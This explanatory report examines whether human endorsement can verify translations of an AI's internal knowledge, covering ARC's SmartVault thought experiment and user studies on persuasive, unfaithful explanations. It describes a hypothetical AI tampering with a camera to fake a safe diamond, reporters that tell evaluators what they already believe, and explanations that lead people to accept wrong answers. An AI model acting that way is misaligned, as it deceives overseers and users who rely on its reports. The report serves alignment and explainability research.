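# Human endorsement of plausible but unfaithful explanations of AI reasoning

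## Why human agreement might serve as a test of what an AI knows

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is an account of an AI system's reasoning that people find convincing although it misdescribes what produced the system's output. Such explanations are easy to produce because a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers in explainable AI study how people respond to them, mainly to learn whether explanations help users decide when to rely on a machine. They also matter to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. One of these researchers' ideas for finding out what a very capable system knows ends with a person judging that a translation of the system's internal workings is correct. That last step fails if people readily approve of wrong translations.

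### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has a camera and too many moving parts for the owner to operate. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted footage and score it, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted footage would score well.

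An action sequence that keeps thieves out scores well, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the footage correctly when the camera has been tampered with, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering is why the footage will look normal. In this sense the model "knows" that the diamond is gone. The knowledge is latent, in that it shapes the prediction but nobody can see it there. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally. They consider only cases that leave little room for dispute, and write that until a formal definition exists "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

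To learn the hidden fact, they add a second output component called a reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy scenes, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they cannot follow.

However, two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilities, and that the two networks contain different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator computes the human's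 variable from the predictor's by going through the points in space, finding the diamond, and checking which of the human's options covers that location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

The two reporters agree on the training scenes because people labelled only scenes they understood. When a scene would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between the two reporters to frame a new training method. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) generalises the human simulator to an "evaluation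 simulator", which tells any evaluator, human or not, what that evaluator already believes. The paper also proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system.

### Ontology mismatch and the endorsement test

An obvious remedy is to make people harder to fool, and Christiano and colleagues work through several ways to do so. The person operating the vault could label the scenes, since they know which trick they have just played. AI assistants could teach people new science. Most ambitiously, people could replace their own picture of the world with whichever Bayes net best predicts the footage.

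That last proposal faces a problem the report calls ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world, and the network that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Its new owners could forecast footage very well and still have no way to ask it about anything else. In the simplest case, a human thinks in terms of solid objects while the AI's model represents atoms. The AI's concepts can also be coarser than ours, as in a model that forecasts social change from principles that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's internal categories are neither coarser nor finer than ours and may have no short description. *ARC's first technical report*, the brief post in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, identifies this mapping between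 an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

They are hopeful because studying a finished network should be much easier than discovering it. Suppose aliens who simulate our universe gave us the program, a computer able to run it, and a renderer that showed us walking around and talking. Working out the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the program to chairs and people might take only a few years. They suggest that once we found the true correspondence, our understanding might "click into place". If people could recognise the right match that way, their recognition could serve as a training target for the reporter.

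The resulting rule, which this report calls the endorsement test, is that a translation counts as correct if people endorse it, perhaps after training in the model's concepts. People endorse a translation when they judge it correct, whether by giving a verdict, rating it or acting on it.

The argument for the test is that few incorrect translations of a model's internal state would make sense to people, so their agreement is evidence that a translation is correct. People hold a vast number of connected beliefs, for instance that objects fall when someone lets go of them, and a translation has to be consistent with all of them. The model could hardly predict so well unless its structure contained counterparts to these regularities. A correct translation therefore inherits its consistency from the model, while an incorrect one needs another source for it, much as a wrong reading of a cipher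 may yield one good sentence and then gibberish.

Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with the possibility that people could recognise the right correspondence. They ask for a description of how people would do so for any network they might receive. In an appendix on interpretability, the direct study of models' internal workings, they explain that where a familiar concept corresponds to some very complicated function of the model's internals, a reporter can "make up" the structure that its evaluators are looking for. The evaluators might then recognise it just as they would the real structure. Experiments can measure how often people approve of false accounts, at least for the AI systems and explanations that exist today.

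### Faithful and plausible explanations

The experiments rely on two terms that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* after finding that many authors conflated them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

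In a hypothetical case, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default. The prediction flips when engineers change only the applicant's postcode, but stays the same when they change only the income. Yet the model's written explanation is that the applicant's income is too low for the sum requested. This explanation is plausible to a loan officer, since loan officers look at income themselves, but it is unfaithful because changing the income didn't affect the prediction. An explanation that named the postcode would be faithful, but would probably strike the officer as odd or improper.

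Whether the applicant would in fact have defaulted is a separate matter, so there are four combinations.

| | Explanation names the postcode (faithful) | Explanation names income (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant would have defaulted (right answer) | The officer learns the truth about the applicant and about the model | The officer reaches the right decision with a false idea of how the model works |
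| The applicant would have repaid (wrong answer) | The officer can see a poor reason and may overrule the model | The officer has a false prediction and a respectable reason to believe it |

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) singles out the lower-left combination, which is easy to forget, in which a model is wrong but its explanation faithfully reports the reasoning behind the error. The upper-right combination is just as easy to miss. Many language models write step-by-step text before they answer, and *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reader may find in that text a valid route to the solution that is not the route the model's computation took. Checking each step can show that the answer follows, but not how the model reached it.

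Friedl and colleagues make a similar distinction for reporters. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. A direct translator attached to a mistaken predictor gives honest answers that are false. Honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system that is in a position to work out the truth, so the difference doesn't matter in the vault example, but it matters a good deal with present systems. A translation is a claim about the model, so the endorsement test depends on people's ability to judge faithfulness, but what people can check for themselves is mostly whether an answer is true.

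Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that people have this ability. People who already understood the model would not need an explanation, they argue, and people who do not understand it have nothing to compare the explanation with. They conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility, and recommend that researchers keep it out of any evaluation of faithfulness. They warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning, may be in the worst position of all. The endorsement test is meant to answer their argument. Its evaluators start out unable to understand the model, then study its concepts until they have something to compare the translation with. The two positions differ on whether this study improves the evaluators' judgement or only their confidence.

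### How much an endorsement is worth

A high rate of approval tells us little by itself, since a judge who approves of everything approves of every correct translation. What matters is how much more often people endorse correct items than incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this in a single number:

P(endorse | correct) / P(endorse | incorrect)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that people endorse an item if it is correct, divided by the probability that they endorse it if it is incorrect. Doctors use the same quantity for diagnostic tests, where, according to *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, it is how many times more likely a result is in people with a disease than in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is correct after people endorse it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

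Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel endorses 90 of 100 correct translations and 60 of 100 incorrect ones. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and 60 per cent of the 150 endorsed translations are correct, compared with 50 per cent of all the translations. Now suppose someone rewrites all the translations in better prose, and the panel endorses 99 of the correct ones and 66 of the incorrect ones. Overall approval rises from 75 to 82.5 per cent, but the ratio is still 1.5, so an endorsement is no stronger evidence that a translation is correct.

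The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one translation in ten is correct to begin with, endorsement by the same panel raises the chance from 10 per cent to about 14. This is a problem for the vault, because two large networks can be matched in so many ways that any particular match starts out improbable. Christiano and colleagues reason the same way about identifying a good reporter. They would divide the probability of the evidence if the reporter matches the two models correctly by the probability of such evidence for a random reporter, and accept the match only if that ratio exceeds the prior improbability of its being right.

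Several weak endorsements can together provide strong evidence. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* shows that, for repeated medical tests, the number of positive results needed to reach a given level of confidence is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a translation starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, three endorsements in a row at a ratio of 10 would bring it to about even odds, while at a ratio of 1.5 it would take eighteen. This calculation assumes that the judges err independently. If a well-written but false account misleads them all for the same reason, endorsements after the first add no evidence.

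The ratio's denominator also depends on which incorrect items the judges see. People may immediately reject a random mismatch but accept one that training has selected because people accept it. A ratio measured with random mismatches may therefore be far too high for errors selected this way.

### What the experiments measure

No experiment has yet tried the endorsement test with people in the form the vault requires. Existing studies measure three other things, each relevant to the test in a different way.

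Many of these studies measure whether people accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, with different kinds of explanation. Half the answers were wrong, and participants were paid for each correct verdict. They were chosen because they could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems, which is roughly the position of the vault's owner. Among other measures, the paper reports precision, the share of endorsed answers that are right. Precision would fall if wrong answers became more common, even if readers judged each answer as well as before. The likelihood ratio would stay the same, so it is better for comparing studies.

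Whether people accept an AI's answers is only indirect evidence of whether its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the "reasons" for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected anything the model had used. Good results in such a study would therefore not prove that the endorsement test works. Bad results would be more informative, because if an explanation persuades people to accept false answers about algebra, there is little reason to expect the same people to reject a false translation of something less familiar.

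Other studies ask people to rate how satisfying, clear or trustworthy they find an explanation. A rating is itself an endorsement, so these studies come closest to the test in form, provided that the researchers know independently what the model did and can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Ratings are a poor measure of anything beyond endorsement. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent taught people an unfamiliar task about Social Security decisions, and their satisfaction with its explanations correlated only weakly with how well they did when tested. They reported being satisfied even with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) recommends recording both ratings and behaviour, because good ratings do not necessarily lead to good performance.

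A smaller body of work tests whether people understand the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates subjective understanding, which researchers measure by questionnaire, from objective understanding, which they measure by setting a task. In the most common kind of task, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In a harder kind, the person predicts which cases the model gets wrong. An explanation's simulatability is how well it helps someone make such predictions. The endorsement test assumes that its judges have learned the model's concepts and do not merely feel that they have, and these tasks check that assumption. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) applies the idea to the text that a model writes before it answers, comparing the steps that readers believe led to one another with the steps that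 did. Levy and colleagues report that the readers failed to identify these causal relations.

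## Explanations of answers that readers cannot check themselves

In most experiments on AI explanations, people see a question and an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to accept the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Later studies of overreliance (following an AI's answer when it is wrong) often start from this result. The result alone does not show that explanations make people worse judges, because the likelihood ratio depends on how much each acceptance rate changes.

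### Exam problems with and without explanations

In their experiment with high-school graduates, Palod and colleagues used problems from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random from the full set so that the results would not depend on a few hand-picked problems. Participants received three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

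The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that text, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. A fourth group read a one-sided post-hoc explanation, written after the answer to justify it. To produce this explanation, the researchers gave a different model, DeepSeek V3, the problem and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They did not ask V3 to deceive, unlike in experiments described later in this report.

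The remaining group read V3's reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be incorrect. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the reasons against the answer were mostly mistakes that a solver could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Ratio implied by precision |
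|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The last column checks the likelihood ratio using the paper's figures for each group's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted), which imply slightly different rates of accepting wrong answers. With the answer alone, people accepted 60.9 of every 100 correct answers, and those made up 53.3 per cent of everything they accepted. In every 200 answers, half of them correct, they therefore accepted about 114, of which 53 were wrong. The same calculation shows that people accepted 55 of every 100 wrong answers with reasoning text,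 52 with the summary, 58 with the one-sided explanation and 47 with arguments for and against. The two methods give meaningfully different results only for reasoning text, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged by one method and raised it by about two points by the other.

In both sets of figures, explanations raised acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. People who read the reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Explanations therefore made a reader's endorsement somewhat better evidence that an answer was right, but it was still weak evidence in every condition. If only one answer in ten were correct, an endorsed answer would have an 11 per cent chance of being correct when readers saw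 no explanation, and a 14 per cent chance when they saw arguments for and against.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their study it was highest, at 47.3 per cent, when people had no explanation, compared with 41.9 per cent with reasoning text and 43.9 per cent with one-sided explanations. These figures conflict with their claim in the introduction that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations both significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They also fit poorly with the description of both as "persuasive but not informative". In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw the answer alone. If so, the explanations were somewhat informative.

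They also say that showing arguments for and against was the only condition in which people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw only the answer, but the summaries had the same effect. The headline claim is easier to defend if it is about the number of errors. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw a one-sided explanation, and a user harmed by each mistake has reason to care about that, no matter how many correct answers they also accept.

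Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so none of these differences is secure. The 95 per cent interval for the likelihood ratio is about 0.9 to 1.4 with the answer alone and about 1.1 to 1.9 with arguments for and against. For the 4-point rise in wrong acceptances under one-sided explanations, the interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the judgements as independent.

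The paper's significance tests compare every other condition with the one in which people read arguments for and against. People in that condition judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). People who read one-sided explanations had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as people who read arguments for and against (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons on each measure. The paper does not test reasoning text or one-sided explanations against the answer alone, and the claim about false trust depends on that comparison.

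Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they did not are the closest match to readers who cannot check an answer themselves. They judged the answer correctly 46.7 per cent of the time when they saw it alone and 51.2 per cent with a one-sided explanation, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their accuracy rose to 56.7 per cent with arguments for and against, and to 58.9 per cent with reasoning text. People who were sure they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, at 80 per cent, and worst with arguments for and against, at 61.5 per cent. These subgroups are smaller than the full conditions, so the ordering may well be noise, but it would make sense that people who can already solve a problem gain little from reading an argument about it.

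After each verdict, the study's participants answered whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They answered yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of the arguments for and against, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts. V3 wrote the two highest-rated kinds without seeing any of R1's reasoning, so they could have matched that reasoning only by coincidence. R1's own text may not describe its computation faithfully either, but it came from the model that gave the answer.

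People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning text helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not. They judged 55.8 per cent of the answers correctly when they found the text helpful, compared with 66.7 per cent when they did not. But they rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a text helpful because they already believed the answer.

### Facts and forecasts

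A larger experiment, with easier reading but harder questions, gives a firmer estimate of the effect of explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight questions each. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. The researchers produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They varied whether participants saw the explanation and whether they saw three links to sources, which were real and mostly accurate.

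| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A ratio below 1 means that people's agreement counted slightly against an answer. This happened because Kim and colleagues wanted questions that most people could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. On such questions the wrong answer is usually the one that sounds right, and they warn that the pattern reflects their materials and may not hold generally. It may still be relevant to the SmartVault, because the vault's search favours actions whose results look good to people and so could favour exactly those cases in which human intuition is wrong.

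Explanations again raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, by 11 and 5 points respectively. However, people could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether Theta had given a good justification, they gave explanations of correct answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not Theta was right.

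Sources, unlike explanations, helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, adding links to sources cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised acceptance of correct ones. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent when they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may arise because more careful people opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Adding an explanation alongside the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9 per cent, perhaps because a satisfying explanation made the links look unnecessary.

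Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with figures of 213 million people out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plan the contradictions, and three questions are too few to separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the questions themselves.

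Still, the argument for the endorsement test depends on people noticing that an incorrect translation is inconsistent. Here the inconsistency was within a single short paragraph and took no special knowledge to spot, yet about seven in ten people agreed.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, not an account of how the model arrived at it. But in their preliminary study, nine of the 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took its responses to include a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of a mathematical solution gave some of them that impression, and citations gave it to others. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, rejected the idea outright. A fourth, who shared their view, said that ChatGPT's explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer. Explanations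 of that kind are close to what a human simulator would produce.

Some answers are uncertain even with all the available evidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

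Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and judge less accurately. Reliance was highest with the neutral explanations, the only kind to differ significantly from the prediction alone. It was lower with the extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. These explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

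In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that the extra reliance came largely from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as, and sometimes more than, reliance on correct ones. If that holds up, the likelihood ratio fell in their study, whereas it rose in the other two experiments. A plausible reason is that the explanations added nothing to the facts about the student, which people could already see, and no argument from those facts could settle whether the student passed. Such explanations make a prediction sound better supported without giving readers a new way to test it.

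### Arguments for and against

If one-sided explanations persuade people too easily, one remedy is to show them the other side as well. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. People judged whether a claim was true after reading two explanations by ChatGPT, one for why it was true and one for why it was false. Seeing both made them more accurate than seeing only a wrong explanation, but less accurate than seeing only a right one.

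The same trade-off appeared with the exam problems. Compared with one-sided explanations, arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 58.0 to 46.9 per cent, but also reduced acceptance of correct ones from 74.0 to 67.7 per cent. The ratio of the second rate to the first still improved, from 1.28 to 1.44. In the fact-checking study, two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing people only the evidence retrieved by a search.

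Part of the effect may occur because people who see two opposing explanations have to choose between them, whereas people who see a one-sided explanation can just accept the AI's answer. Other designs that give people a second option seem to work similarly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes earlier work in which a second opinion, from another AI or from other people, reduced overreliance in certain situations.

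Having to choose between opposing explanations makes people less credulous, but it improves their judgment only if the true side is easier to argue for. In Si and colleagues' study, participants often explained their correct decisions by saying that the correct side was more thorough or convincing, or that the wrong side contained factual errors or bad reasoning. Sometimes ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side, so both explanations reached the same verdict. People were relying on weaknesses in the false arguments, which might be less common with a more capable model.

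### Why some explanations help people catch errors

Explanations do sometimes reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this depends on how much effort checking takes. Someone who receives an AI's answer can solve the problem alone, use the explanation to check the answer, or simply accept it, which takes no effort but risks a mistake. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. The researchers suggest that in many earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

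They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. In small mazes the highlighted path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could solve those mazes easily without it. The researchers had expected the path to help in medium-sized mazes, but it did not. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit.

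Some participants received the path as a list of words ("left, up, right") beside the maze instead of as a highlighted line. The list contained the same information, but following it through a large maze took a lot of work, and people who had it relied on wrong answers about as much as people with no explanation. When the researchers instead coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also relied on wrong answers less when a correctly solved maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

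In the final study, participants could give up part of their payment to see the AI's explanation along with its suggested exit. They gave up more for highlighted paths than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in small ones. This suggests that they valued an explanation roughly by how much work it saved them.

Mazes make it unusually easy to check an AI's answer from its explanation. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no flaw that its reader can find. Checking the path also shows only whether the answer is right, not how the AI found it.

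In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to ordinary use of language models. They assigned 80 science and engineering students to four groups of 20. Each student answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which had got six of them right.

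| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised agreement with its correct answers and also helped students overcome its errors. Students who saw these explanations were the only group to score above the AI's own 60 per cent. Cohen and colleagues count a student as recovering from an error only when the student rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks the right one, so a student who picks a different wrong answer has neither followed the AI nor recovered.

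With explanations, students therefore accepted at most 52.5 per cent of the wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio was at least 1.7, higher than in any condition of the other experiments. With the answer alone, they accepted at most 72.5 per cent, so the ratio was at least 0.86, with no known upper limit. We can be confident that accuracy improved with explanations, but less confident about how much more strongly an endorsement indicated a correct answer. The paper also reports the same test statistic for the differences in recovery and in accuracy, so one of them is probably a misprint.

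The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among groups of 20 people, those who read a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2 per cent of its correct answers but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its errors. That was the lowest recovery rate of any kind of support, though the differences fell just short of significance. In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Seeing the explanation left accuracy at 48.8 per cent but raised their confidence.

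The effort needed to check an explanation can account for much of this pattern. A law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, and a good explanation directs the reader to the sentence that rules an option out. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader then has to match to the shapes themselves. Cohen and colleagues give a similar account, but caution that the studies also used different models and that their design cannot separate these causes.

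The account fits the other experiments too. The explanations of trivia answers supplied the deciding facts, so a reader could test them only by opening a source or noticing a contradiction. Only a reader who knows calculus can check an argument about an integral line by line. No amount of checking would have settled the answers to the forecasting questions about incomes and students.

Bansal and colleagues also used law-school questions, but their explanations did not reduce overreliance, which is harder to explain. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those explanations were too complicated to follow. The newer study gives this some support, because it reused Bansal and colleagues' expert explanations and students rated them less clear than ChatGPT-5's (3.7 against 4.4 out of 5). But a clear explanation is not necessarily easy to check. Readers of the exam problems found V3's one-sided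 explanations the most helpful, and also accepted the most wrong answers with them. Except with the mazes, none of these studies varied how hard an explanation was to check while keeping its content the same.

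## Explanations given to professionals and to people trained for the task

How hard an explanation is to check depends on both the explanation and the reader. A doctor can compare a description of an X-ray with the X-ray, while most patients can only judge whether the description sounds medical. Judges in the endorsement test are also allowed to train first, which may make their approval better evidence, depending on what they learn.

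Knowledge of the subject, such as a radiologist's knowledge of lungs, helps people tell whether an answer is true. Instruction about AI's failings teaches them, for instance, that chatbots can confidently state invented facts. This might make people check more carefully, or it might only make them suspicious of everything. If they only became more suspicious, they would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and the likelihood ratio might not change.

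The endorsement test relies on people learning the model's own concepts, which means studying what its internal states represent until they can use those concepts themselves. But nearly all the experiments with professionals concern subject knowledge or instruction about AI instead.

### Knowledge of the subject

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. They first asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI diagnosed ten correctly. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process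 images, produced the written explanations for diagnoses that a different model had made.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

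Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who got a case wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations therefore added 4.8 points to acceptance of right diagnoses and 6.5 points to acceptance of wrong ones. That lowers the likelihood ratio unless people were already accepting wrong diagnoses considerably more often than right ones. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its lopsided shape. A lay reader could see this in the photograph but might not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

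The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed these doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), lead author Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, whereas for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

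This may be right, but the doctors' accuracy is weak evidence for it. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted the AI's error, but their accuracy score stays the same.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They counted as "deferential" anyone who answered correctly only when the AI was right, and found more such people among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037). However, this measure does not distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Participants saw an average of two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI entirely, and was right 11.5 per cent of the time, would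 have a 69 to 78 per cent chance of getting all of those cases wrong and so being counted as deferential. Students who knew less would be counted as deferential even more often.

Comparing doctors by the order in which they saw the information is fairer, because the researchers assigned that order at random. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. But the study divided its 153 doctors into eight groups, so this figure is based on fewer than 40 people.

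Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave clinicians a task they were better prepared for. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, and for each image an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, which was correct 70 per cent of the time. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The model that wrote the explanations had learned from sentences in real radiology reports, so it described the location and size of abnormalities much as a radiologist would.

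Three experienced radiologists scored how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues distinguish clinical correctness from faithfulness. An explanation can describe a shadow on the lung accurately even if the shadow had no influence on the model's output. It can also be mostly correct when the AI's finding is wrong, or vice versa.

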